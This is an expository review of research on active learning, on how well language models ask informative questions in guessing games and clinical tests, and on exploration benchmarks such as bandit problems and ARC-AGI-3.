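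They then added data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each photograph, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Accuracy rose for every selection rule, and the rules ended up within 0.4% of each other. Semi-supervised learning, in which the network also learns from the unlabelled photographs, helped far more than selection did. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen photographs, it nearly matched the accuracy that the selection rules had reached with 20,000 labels.

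Mittal and colleagues also tried small budgets, with at most 2,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for CIFAR-100. No selection rule consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse. The best result came from semi-supervised learning with labels for randomly chosen images.

Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, tested eleven methods on eight problems in which a network predicts numbers, such as the noise of an aircraft wing or the drag on a yacht's hull. Each method started with labels for 80 random examples and added 40 at a time over 50 rounds. They also varied how many candidates a method could choose from in each round. Eight of the methods sometimes did worse than random choice. The other three, including core-set, never did, and all three favour examples that are far apart.

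In *Deep Active Learning: A Reality Check*, Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024) compared five selection rules with random choice on four sets of photographs and found mixed results. Entropy, one of the oldest rules, finished ahead of random choice on all four. It led by about 3 percentage points for most of the CIFAR-10 run, and ended more than 7 points ahead on Caltech-101 and more than 4 ahead on Caltech-256. None of the newer rules clearly beat entropy, and one finished below random choice on Caltech-256. Gashi and colleagues also found that the official code for another method had mistakenly reported accuracy on its own training data.

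Entropy sampling often took many rounds to outperform random selection. On CIFAR-100, where each round added 1,000 labels, it was clearly ahead only after the twelfth round. Someone labelling just 5,000 examples would have done better to choose them at random.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Chance is part of the explanation. In *Towards Comparable Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and Schmidt-Thieme (2023) ran the same experiment 50 times and checked what fewer runs would have shown. They recommend 50 runs because, with fewer than ten, lucky and unlucky draws gave drastically different results. Mittal and colleagues averaged two or three runs, and Ren and colleagues and Gashi and colleagues each averaged five, so differences of half a percent in such studies mean very little.

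The experimenter's settings also affect the results. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, list three earlier surveys that found uncertainty sampling best and two that preferred other rules. Each of the first three recommended a different version of uncertainty sampling. They ran the largest comparison so far, testing 28 rules on 92 datasets with more than 4.6 million combinations of settings. Even a rule's implementation had a surprising influence on the results. They suggest that surveys with different settings agree only by chance.

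Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, returned to Mittal's question with 20 runs per experiment. On three sets of photographs, selection rules alone improved on random choice by 1–4%. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning (which they take to include starting from a pretrained network) improved on it by up to 60%. The selection rules margin, BADGE and Galaxy still gave a small, statistically significant gain when added to the best combination of the other techniques. Core-set did not do so consistently.

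The fairest summary for standard photographs is probably that selection gives a real but small gain and that other techniques should come first. Selection also takes more computation, because adding 500 labels at a time up to a total of 10,000–30,000 means training the network 20 to 60 times instead of once.

Core-set's good results in Ren and colleagues' tests do not contradict this. Their problems have at most 14 input variables, so the distance between two examples is easy to measure. With photographs, core-set has to rely on the network's internal representations to measure similarity.

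### Causes of failure

A rule that relies on the model's uncertainty can work poorly from a cold start, because the model's uncertainty estimates must be roughly accurate. After ten labelled messages, a spam filter's probabilities are close to meaningless, and neural networks tend to be overconfident anyway. This may be why BALD trailed random choice for the first four rounds on CIFAR-10 in Gashi and colleagues' tests.

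Labelling the messages a filter is most uncertain about can produce redundant batches. If the filter is unsure about a new kind of delivery notice and there are 300 copies in the mailbox, the 40 most uncertain messages may all be that notice. Ren and colleagues showed that a larger pool can make this worse. With more candidates, the top 40 cluster around the highest-scoring point, and the fortieth label teaches the model almost nothing.

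**Outliers.** The message farthest from all the others may be a corrupted file or a note in a language that nobody else writes in. Core-set selects such messages by design, and uncertainty sampling often does too, but their labels help with few other messages. A rule called TypiClust instead picks typical examples from dense groups that have no labels yet, but it can't find the unusual cases that a more advanced model needs.

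Ren and colleagues found no pool size that worked best on all their problems. Finding the best of six sizes for a new problem would mean running the campaign six times at up to 2,000 labels each, which defeats the purpose of saving labels. Gashi and colleagues' results show how much one setting can affect accuracy. At 2,000 labels on CIFAR-10, entropy sampling beat random choice by 1.4 points when it chose 1,000 photographs per round. When it chose 500 per round, its accuracy was 3.5 to 4 points lower, about 2 points below random choice.

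An active learner deliberately collects hard cases, so its labels do not represent the data as a whole. McEwen and colleagues point out that an error rate measured on these labels will look too high, and that a detection threshold set on them will be wrong for ordinary data. The owner of the filter therefore needs a separate random sample to check it, and published estimates of labelling savings almost never count the labels in that sample.

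The bias also affects the next model, because labels that resolved one network's confusions may not be the most useful for another. Randomly selected labels avoid this problem. McEwen and colleagues cite work by Lowell and colleagues in which the gains did not reliably carry over to a different type of model trained on the same labels. Archives of wildlife recordings outlast many generations of software, so the review recommends storing a note of how each dataset was selected.

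### Selection with a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Its training gives it some information about most tasks before anyone labels an example, so it might avoid the cold start. Bayer and Reuter (2024), in *ActiveLLM*, gave GPT-4 a short explanation of active learning and 200 unlabelled texts, and asked it to choose 32 for labelling. They trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on those 32.

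When BERT had to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, its accuracy rose from 56% with randomly chosen training texts to 73% with texts chosen by GPT-4. On seven other tasks the gains were between 0.1 and 4.5 points. Mistral Large's choices produced a gain of 17 points on one task, but only from 36% to 53%, about what random guessing would score on a question with two answers. For these tasks Bayer and Reuter used one random sample per task as the baseline, so an unlucky draw may explain part of any gain. On a set of tweets about cyber threats, where they drew five random samples, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.72 (where 1 is perfect), with a spread between runs of about 0.05.

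The advantage over random choice had mostly disappeared by about 100 labels. Bayer and Reuter also let GPT-4 choose in several rounds, but they left out the labels of its earlier choices because language models had generally ignored them. GPT-4 was therefore picking a good starting sample more than learning from the labels. It often described a strategy before choosing, but Bayer and Reuter considered it nearly impossible to tell whether it followed the strategy.

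In the published version, Bayer, Lutz and Reuter (2026) add OpenAI's o1 as a selector and report improvements to three methods designed for learning from very few examples. GPT-4 and o1 are far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may well choose better. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) also concentrates on the first batch, using a foundation model to sort the examples into clusters and picking a varied sample from them.

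A foundation model can also supply labels. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a foundation model and a small model both predict a category for every example. Where the two together are confident, the small model trains on the foundation model's label, and people label only some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach needs less than half as many human labels as the best competing method.

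Their figures suggest that much of the saving on photographs comes from the free labels rather than from better questions. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pool labelled, the method scored 80.4% on test photographs, against 72.9% for the best standard rule. The foundation model alone, with no human labels, scored 80.2%. On a set of news articles where the foundation model alone scored only 26.6%, the method scored 68.2% and BADGE scored 76.4%.

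Random choice is a strong competitor even when the model being trained is a modern language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests selection for preference data, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the model learns to give more answers like it. The selection method first looks for prompts the model is uncertain about, then filters the pairs of answers by the gap in their estimated quality. Random selection was hard to beat, possibly because the current model writes the candidate answers, so even a random pair is relevant to what it still has to learn.

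### Rare classes and costly labels

Defenders of active learning reply that photographs in equal-sized categories are the wrong test. A random sample contains plenty of examples from each of ten equally common categories, but it can easily miss a rare one, which was Lewis and Gale's original argument.

Zhang and colleagues' tables offer some support. Their scores give each category equal weight, however rare it is. On one unbalanced set of questions sorted by type, random choice scored 83.4% with a tenth of the pool labelled, while core-set and BADGE both scored about 94%. On one unbalanced set of news articles, BADGE beat random choice by 10 points. But when they unbalanced the same two collections in a different way, the best standard rule beat random choice by only 4 points on the questions and 0.1 on the news articles, so a large gain is possible when some categories are rare, but not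 guaranteed.

Some labelling projects aim only to find rare cases. McEwen and colleagues describe projects in which a model searches months of recordings for the calls of a rare or invasive species, and an expert confirms each one. Researchers can judge these projects by counting the confirmed calls, even if the classifier doesn't improve.

Active learning can save more money when labels are expensive. Gonsior and colleagues cite a price of $6.40 for outlining the objects in one image, so a selection rule that halved a set of 2,000 such images would save $6,400, enough to justify a lot of retraining. Avoiding 1,000 spam labels might save only an hour of clicking. But high label costs are a weaker argument for active learning than they seem, because they also mean small budgets, and the rules were least reliable with small budgets in Mittal and colleagues' tests. Mittal and colleagues also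 tried a task in which every pixel needs a label, and say that it confirmed their findings.

Examples chosen by a model can also take longer to label, because the cases that confuse a model often confuse people too. McEwen and colleagues report that experts sometimes have to skip them. If the chosen examples take twice as long to label, labelling half as many saves no time.

In wildlife monitoring, where experts are scarce and many species are rare, McEwen and colleagues report that active learning reduced the number of labels needed by 64% on average, and by up to 89%, in studies with a random baseline. That average comes from only seven of the 164 studies they reviewed, and most of the literature consists of simulations. Of 66 studies on particular groups of animals, 20 described real deployments.

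### What practitioners report

In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who work on language technology about their experience. The paper appeared at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, and its 2025 preprint, *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?*, gives detailed figures. The survey was open for six weeks from December 2024, and 144 of the 171 people who started it finished. Most worked at universities, though a substantial share worked in industry. Europe, and especially Germany, was overrepresented.

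Nearly all of them (138) had at some point lacked labelled data, and about half had used active learning. In a similar 2009 survey by Tomanek and Olsson, 20% had. This doesn't show that use has more than doubled, because the 2009 survey recruited only through mailing lists, while Romberg and colleagues also wrote personally to 601 people who had published on active learning. Romberg and colleagues say that neither sample represents the field.

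Forty-eight respondents had used active learning with human annotators, and 33 of them described a project begun in 2020 or later. They judged 30 of these projects (91%) successful, and active learning effective in 22 (67%). So in at least eight successful projects, the respondent did not judge active learning effective. Most of the projects used small language models such as BERT, and only two used a model with more than a billion parameters. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common selection rule, and projects most often stopped because the budget had run out.

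Without a second team labelling random examples for comparison, a respondent who calls active learning effective is estimating how the project would have gone without it. People who had a good experience may also have been more willing to answer 52 questions about it. The 67% therefore reflects the opinions of a group that probably favours active learning, and it can't be compared with the 1–4% from simulations. The survey does show that people use the method on real projects and that, of the 48 who have tried it, 42 would use it again and two would not.

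The complaints are more informative than the success rate, because respondents had little reason to exaggerate them. Respondents who had been disappointed by active learning most often blamed a lack of suitable software (24%), the work of setting it up (21%) and poor performance (21%). Another 15% mentioned a biased sample, and the same share said that the data depended too much on the model used to select it. Among respondents who had never used active learning, half said they lacked the expertise, a quarter had never heard of it, and only 14% doubted that it works.

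Tomanek and Olsson's respondents had named the same main obstacles in 2009: complicated set-up, poor tools and no way to know in advance whether the method would save money. Language models have made the first two easier to fix, since they can write much of the software. Predicting the saving is harder, because the only sure way to measure it is to label a random sample as well.

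## Tests of whether language models ask informative questions

In a labelling campaign, people fix the form of the question and the learner only chooses which example to have labelled. A language model can write any question, so researchers also test how good its questions are.

### How the tests work

In these tests, the experimenter hides a fact from the model and lets it ask a limited number of questions. An oracle, usually called the answerer, responds. It may be a script that looks up the answer or another language model that knows the hidden fact. In 20 Questions, the most common test, the model has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify something like an animal or a celebrity. If each question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can distinguish among about a million.

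Tests that use guessing games usually score a model by the share of games in which it names the secret. An experimenter with a list of possible secrets can also score each question by its expected information gain, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no question.

To do well in a real conversation, a model has to notice that it lacks some information, choose a question that would supply it, and use the answer. The game 20 Questions does not test the first skill, because its rules require the model to ask questions. Its success rate combines the other two skills, so a model that asks excellent questions can still lose if it forgets an earlier answer, such as that the animal cannot fly.

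### Results from recent models

Most published scores come from models of 2024 and 2025. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) covers the newest models in these tests, six that it compared in September 2026. The model asking questions sees the opening paragraphs of 4 to 1,024 Wikipedia articles, one of which is the target. It gets exactly as many yes-or-no questions as it would need if each answer halved the remaining candidates, which is ten for 1,024 articles, and then has to name one article. A second copy of the same model answers each question, seeing only that question and the target article.

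| Model | Games won (of 68) | Opening questions with the answer "yes" | Information per opening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 49% | 1.00 bit |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 41% | 0.98 bit |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 34% | 0.92 bit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49% | 1.00 bit |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 44% | 0.99 bit |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 22% | 0.76 bit |

The order of the top five models may be largely due to chance, but all of them clearly beat Claude Opus 5. On the sets of 1,024 articles, the five together won 22 of 40 games (55%), while random guessing would win about one in a thousand. To win 55% of ten-question games, a model and its copy have to get about 94% of the steps right. Longer reasoning did not help much. On the largest sets, Grok 4.6 produced more than four times as much text per game as GPT-5.6 Sol and won the same number of games.

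GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained a full bit of information from their opening questions. They were also the two models that often asked about titles, for example whether the title begins with a letter from A to G. Such questions made up about a quarter of those they asked on sets of 64 articles or more. A model can split a set exactly in half by counting titles, which is harder to do with a category such as "people".

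Potash used three of the models as judges to find out why each game was lost. For the five leading models, 62% of losses came from questions that never separated the target from the article the model guessed, and 36% came from a wrong answer by the second copy. For Claude Opus 5, 80% of losses came from wrong answers, nearly all of them a "no" that should have been "yes". In seven games, the second copy answered "no" when asked whether an article about a person was about an individual human. The last column of the table therefore makes Claude Opus 5's questions look worse than they were. The judges agreed on about 98% of verdicts, but no person checked the verdicts.

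Only about 3% of losses involved a model naming an article that the answers had ruled out. These models rarely failed at the final inference, at least when they could see the full list of candidates.

The task is harder when a model has to think of the candidates itself. In *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026), models could ask up to 15 multiple-choice questions to identify each of 960 specialist concepts, such as the disease reticular dysgenesis. The best model, GPT-5, identified 33.4% of them. GPT-5 and most of the other models tested date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

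Open models that reason at length before replying mostly did worse than standard ones. Qwen3-235B scored 6.6% in its reasoning version and 12.6% in its standard version. The reasoning models tended to settle on a candidate early and then ask questions to confirm it, which yields little information if the candidate is wrong. However, a low score can also reflect missing knowledge, because a model cannot name a disease that was not in its training data.

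### Choosing each question by calculation

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a procedure around existing models that estimates the information gain of possible questions before asking one. The first half of the name stands for Bayesian experimental design, the approach that goes back to Lindley. Suppose the secret is a celebrity, and the answers so far have established that he is a man born in the twentieth century. Each turn then has five steps:

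1. The model lists a varied set of people who might fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley.
2. The program tests each candidate by having the model answer the earlier questions about that person. It discards anyone whose answers conflict with the real ones and treats the rest as equally likely.
3. The model proposes several new questions.
4. For each question, the model predicts the answer for every remaining candidate, and the program calculates the expected information gain from these predictions.
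5. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer.

In an illustration with made-up numbers, asking whether an unidentified person is European gains 0.80 bits of information about who he is, because the candidates divide fairly evenly and each has a clear answer. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, because the answer would stay uncertain even if his identity were known.

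BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting, in which the model simply writes the next question. GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 celebrities with direct prompting and 86 with BED-LLM. All six models tested are from 2024, and newer models that already ask good questions have less to gain.

The procedure corrects two faults. Models were overconfident, assigning most of the probability to a few candidates too early. They also lost or failed to apply earlier answers, and kept suggesting candidates that those answers had ruled out. Both faults worsened as the game went on, and even GPT-4o had them.

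Choudhury and colleagues removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. Without the check in step 2, GPT-4o's success with animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it reached with direct prompting. Success also fell without the calculation in step 4. When GPT-4o had the checked candidates and the proposed questions but chose a question by its own judgement, it identified 70% of the animals and 50% of the celebrities. BED-LLM therefore improves both the choice of questions and the use of answers, so its success rate alone does not measure either skill separately.

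The method also helped when the model had to learn a user's taste in films by asking five multiple-choice questions. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the question with the most uncertain answer, did no better than direct prompting in that test.

### Training models to ask better questions

BED-LLM has to run the model many times for every question. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) did the calculation during training instead, which is what "amortising" means here. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the estimated gain of its questions and for naming the secret quickly. The trained model writes its questions directly and plays 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

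Training more than doubled the success rate of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but raised that of the 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Hartmann and colleagues also ran their own version of BED-LLM, which did worse than direct prompting when the larger model had to identify animals. BED-LLM had never lowered the success rate in its original tests, so its benefit may depend on implementation details.

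A model can also learn by distillation, which means training it to reproduce another system's behaviour. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) used a small program as the teacher instead of a language model. The program's beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible solutions. It updates them after each answer and asks the question with the highest expected gain. They ran the teacher on thousands of practice games and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce its questions. In the main version, Llama also learned to write down the teacher's current beliefs before each move.

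The test games come from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), and a script answers the questions in all three:

- **Circuits.** The model has to work out three hidden logic circuits, each with three on-off inputs. It can test 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input, and must deduce the other six results.
- **Words.** The model has to find one of 40 five-letter words. After each attempt it learns which letters are correct and which are in the wrong place.
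- **Films.** The model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends a new one.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher | Best language model reported earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with all three circuits correct | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | – |
| Individual circuits correct | 0.7% | 97.4% | 100% | 39.8% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | – |
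| Film recommendation score (out of 100) | 50.4 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 84.3 |

Both earlier scores are from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that was given different prompts and had no special training for these puzzles. The table therefore compares a small model trained for these puzzles with an older general-purpose model, and doesn't show how current models would do.

Li and colleagues changed the teacher to see which part of it mattered. In one control, the teacher kept its beliefs but asked random questions. When students learned only the questions and not the written beliefs, this teacher's student solved 50% of the circuit games, compared with 92% for the student of the gain-maximising teacher. In another control, the teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model almost nine times the student's size, and its student solved no circuit games. The 70B model had solved only 0.2% of the practice games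 itself, so this control does not show what a competent language model could teach.

In the word game, a model can ask good questions and still score poorly. In 80% of its games, the untrained model's first three attempts ruled out every word but one, yet it took 32 attempts on average because it did not work out which word was left. Training on the teacher's guesses alone reduced the average to 19 attempts, and adding the written beliefs reduced it to 3.4.

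The skill did not carry over to an unseen kind of puzzle. Li and colleagues trained student models on two of the games and tested them on the third. The student that had not practiced on circuits solved none of them, and its questions gave it enough information to identify the circuit in only 5% of games, compared with 46% for the untrained model. It had apparently learned procedures specific to the puzzles it practiced, which made it worse at a new one.

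### Noticing that something is missing

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, designed problems in which they knew which facts were missing. In one of their logic puzzles, a model may need to learn whether two unstated facts are true before it can prove or disprove a third. This design let them measure the three skills separately. They again tested mostly older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

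On the logic puzzles, models classed only 0.6% of incomplete problems as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

Choosing the right questions was harder. When the models had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the puzzle, none was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts they needed helped only modestly. The same models solved the puzzles when they had all the facts, so they failed because they asked the wrong questions and stopped too soon. A bad first question usually did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, scores in games where only the second question asked about a needed fact were within 5 points of scores in games where the first one did.

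Huang and colleagues tested how well models use answers, separately from how well they ask questions, by giving several models the same finished game of 20 Questions and asking each to name the secret. Stronger models succeeded more often. In the full games, early questions eliminated most of the candidates, but later ones often did not distinguish between the last few.

In all these tests, the prompt tells the model that it may ask or that something may be missing. In ordinary use, a model given an incomplete request can guess what the user meant and proceed without asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask a clarifying question, so a test of whether a model notices ambiguity can overstate how often it will ask.

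The software around a model, called a harness, also affects how often an agent asks for information. *AM-Bench* (2026) took 48 tasks for agents and made six incomplete versions of each, with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. It paired five models with four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The frequency of requests for information varied more between harnesses than between models. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

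Asking more questions does not always help. *LHAW* (2026) compared agents on incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking the user. On a set of programming tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without asking and gained nothing from the tool. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of runs but gained more per question than any other model on any of the sets. Gain per question combines all three skills, and it favours agents that ask rarely, though a user might prefer a few extra questions to a failed task.

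### Clinical questions

Results on MediQ, a medical benchmark, show how hard it is to judge a model's questions by its final answers. A model playing the doctor receives part of a patient's record, can question a simulated patient, and then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Hartmann and colleagues tested their models on MediQ after training them only on 20 Questions. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it chose to answer and was wrong fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and that share rose slightly. These results are at best weak evidence that training on a guessing game makes a model better at questioning patients.

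Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60–70% of the cases in MediQ correctly from the initial information, without asking any questions. High accuracy on MediQ can therefore reflect medical knowledge and lucky guesses more than good questions.

One clinical test records which facts the model obtained. It uses decision trees from guidelines and textbooks, in which one finding determines what to check next. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should follow. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they obtained every fact they needed, which a score that only counts the facts collected would not show.

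### What a simulated answerer leaves out

A script such as the one for the circuits makes no mistakes, but it can only handle questions its author anticipated. When models write their own questions, experimenters usually have another language model answer them, and its answers can be wrong.

Potash describes a trial game with 32 articles in which Claude Opus 5, as the questioner, divided the candidates almost perfectly at every turn. The target was a Spanish media group, but the answerer wrongly said it was not associated with a country in Europe, because an early version of the instructions told it to use only the article, which did not mention Europe. The questioner could not detect the error and used its last three questions on articles that did not include the target.

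If the questioner and answerer are copies of one model, they may interpret words the same way and share misconceptions, which could make the game easier than questioning a stranger. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also paired different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage, though this doesn't establish that it would do so with human answerers.

Simulated answerers also respond readily to questions that people would struggle with. In *Game of Thought* (2026), models told to split the candidates evenly asked whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. The experimenters changed the prompt to prevent such questions because real respondents may find them hard to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 asked the same kind of question in Potash's games. Such questions would be useless in a clinic, because a patient with an undiagnosed illness doesn't know its name.

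*Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which missing information most affects an agent's success on software tasks and, separately, which questions a user can answer. The user in the study is simulated, and real people may also misunderstand a question, change their minds or lose patience.

Most of these tests also count every question equally, although Huang and colleagues note that real questions differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk. If a test counts only turns, asking a patient about diet counts the same as ordering a biopsy.

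## Tests of exploration in unfamiliar environments

A bad question in a guessing game wastes only a turn. But a learner often has to earn rewards while it learns, and gathering information leaves it fewer actions for using that information.

### Exploring and exploiting

The simplest model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Suppose a gambler has 100 free plays to divide between two machines. Machine A pays $1 on half of its plays and machine B on 70%, but the gambler doesn't know this. The gambler explores by playing a machine to find out how well it pays, and exploits by playing whichever machine has the better record so far.

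If the gambler tries each machine once, there is a 15% chance that A pays and B doesn't. A gambler who only exploits will then play A until the end, because A's average will always stay above B's average of zero. B pays 20 cents more per play on average, so this mistake costs about $20. Researchers use the term "regret" for the shortfall compared with always playing the best machine.

A gambler who splits the plays evenly gives up $10. Trying each machine ten times and then staying with the winner lowers the expected regret to about $5. The ten plays on A cost $2, and the 18% chance of picking the wrong machine for the remaining 80 plays accounts for the rest. But the best length for the trial depends on how different the machines are, which the gambler doesn't yet know.

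An upper-confidence rule avoids fixing the length in advance. It gives each machine an optimistic score and plays the machine with the highest one. In a common version, UCB1, the score is

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 20 plays, A has paid 8 times out of 16 and B once out of 4. A scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11 and B scores 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47, so the rule plays B despite its worse record. If B pays once in the next four plays, its score drops to 1.14, against 1.13 for A, and one more loss sends the rule back to A. The bonus of a neglected machine slowly grows, so the rule never gives up on any machine for good. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

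### Language models and option names

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The models often settled on one option after a few tries and never went back to the best one. GPT-4 explored well with only one of the prompt designs, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and replaced the raw list of past results with a summary. Those models are long out of date, but the study showed that exploration can depend heavily on the design of the prompt.

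UCB1 uses only numbers, whereas a language model also reads the options' names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested whether the names matter, starting from the best of the 2024 prompts. The three options gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. In some runs their names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matching the rewards or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives the regret for runs in which the model recommended clothes and each option's reward was fixed. Regret is 0 if the model always chooses the best option and 1 if it always chooses the worst.

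| Player | Random names | Matching names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Trying each option once would have revealed the best one, but when the names were swapped so that the worst option was called "Highest", OLMo chose it on almost every turn. Starting with "Highest" is sensible, since names usually carry information, but OLMo never checked the others. It also explored poorly when the names meant nothing.

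Gemini was much less sensitive to rank names, but swapping names that drew on general knowledge about which clothes suit a user and a climate raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56. All three models are fairly small, and Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

The sign of the reward also affected the models' choices. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payout, giving −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and the names influenced them less. The subtraction should not matter to a player who wants the highest total, because the differences between the options stay the same. Apparently, a first result of 75 was high enough for the models to stop exploring, while −25 led them to try something else, although each was the best result available.

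### Curiosity rewards and the noisy TV

In a bandit problem, an agent sees the result of every choice immediately, but in a maze it may get no reward until it reaches the exit, thousands of steps later. Counting how often it has tried each option doesn't help much, because almost every view of a large maze is new.

One solution is to have the agent reward itself for finding things it cannot yet predict. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see after each action, and the size of the prediction error is the agent's curiosity reward. An unexplored corridor attracts the agent because the error there is large. As the agent gets to know the corridor, the error shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere.

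Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails to encourage exploration if the maze contains a television showing random static. The agent can't predict the next frame, so its error never shrinks and it stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly than it did without the television.

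Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the error. These made-up numbers show the difference:

| Visit | Error in corridor | Improvement in corridor | Error at TV | Improvement at TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

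An agent that seeks prediction errors prefers the television from the third visit on. An agent that seeks learning progress, meaning a reduction in those errors, gets none from the television and leaves the corridor once it has little left to learn there. Uncertainty sampling favors noise, as error-seeking does, while learning progress is more similar to expected information gain.

Learning progress is harder to measure than error. Errors fluctuate, so the agent needs many visits to detect a trend, and a skill that takes a hundred attempts to show any improvement looks like random noise until then. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the learning is useful, so an agent could keep getting better at predicting a television drama and never look for the exit.

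### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions on machine reasoning, describes 135 small video games built to test exploration. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so option names can't mislead a language model. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine everything the player has learned.

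In this benchmark every action is a query to the game, and the score depends on how many the player needs. Reasoning, rereading old moves and running code do not count. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot inflate the total. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and at that point the official test ends its attempt. Later levels count for more than early ones.

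A typical person would score below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for each level comes from the middle-ranked result among those who completed it. People who gave up do not lower the baseline, and a game could qualify even if only two of the ten finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

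Before the full release, the foundation held a preview competition on a few of the games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, a signal similar to a curiosity reward. The top two entries both searched as many actions as they could to find a winning sequence. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

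Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. In a run with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

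ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could complete the games. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that has understood a game's mechanics usually needs about as many actions as a person.

Needing half the actions does not establish that Astra explores twice as well. The count combines the actions used to discover the rules with those used to carry out a plan, so a model that plans perfectly once it knows the rules could save many actions without exploring any better. *ARC-AGI-3* offers a way to separate the two, because it also estimates the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need. The extra actions on a first attempt are roughly the actions used to explore. ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with people does not separate them from the rest.

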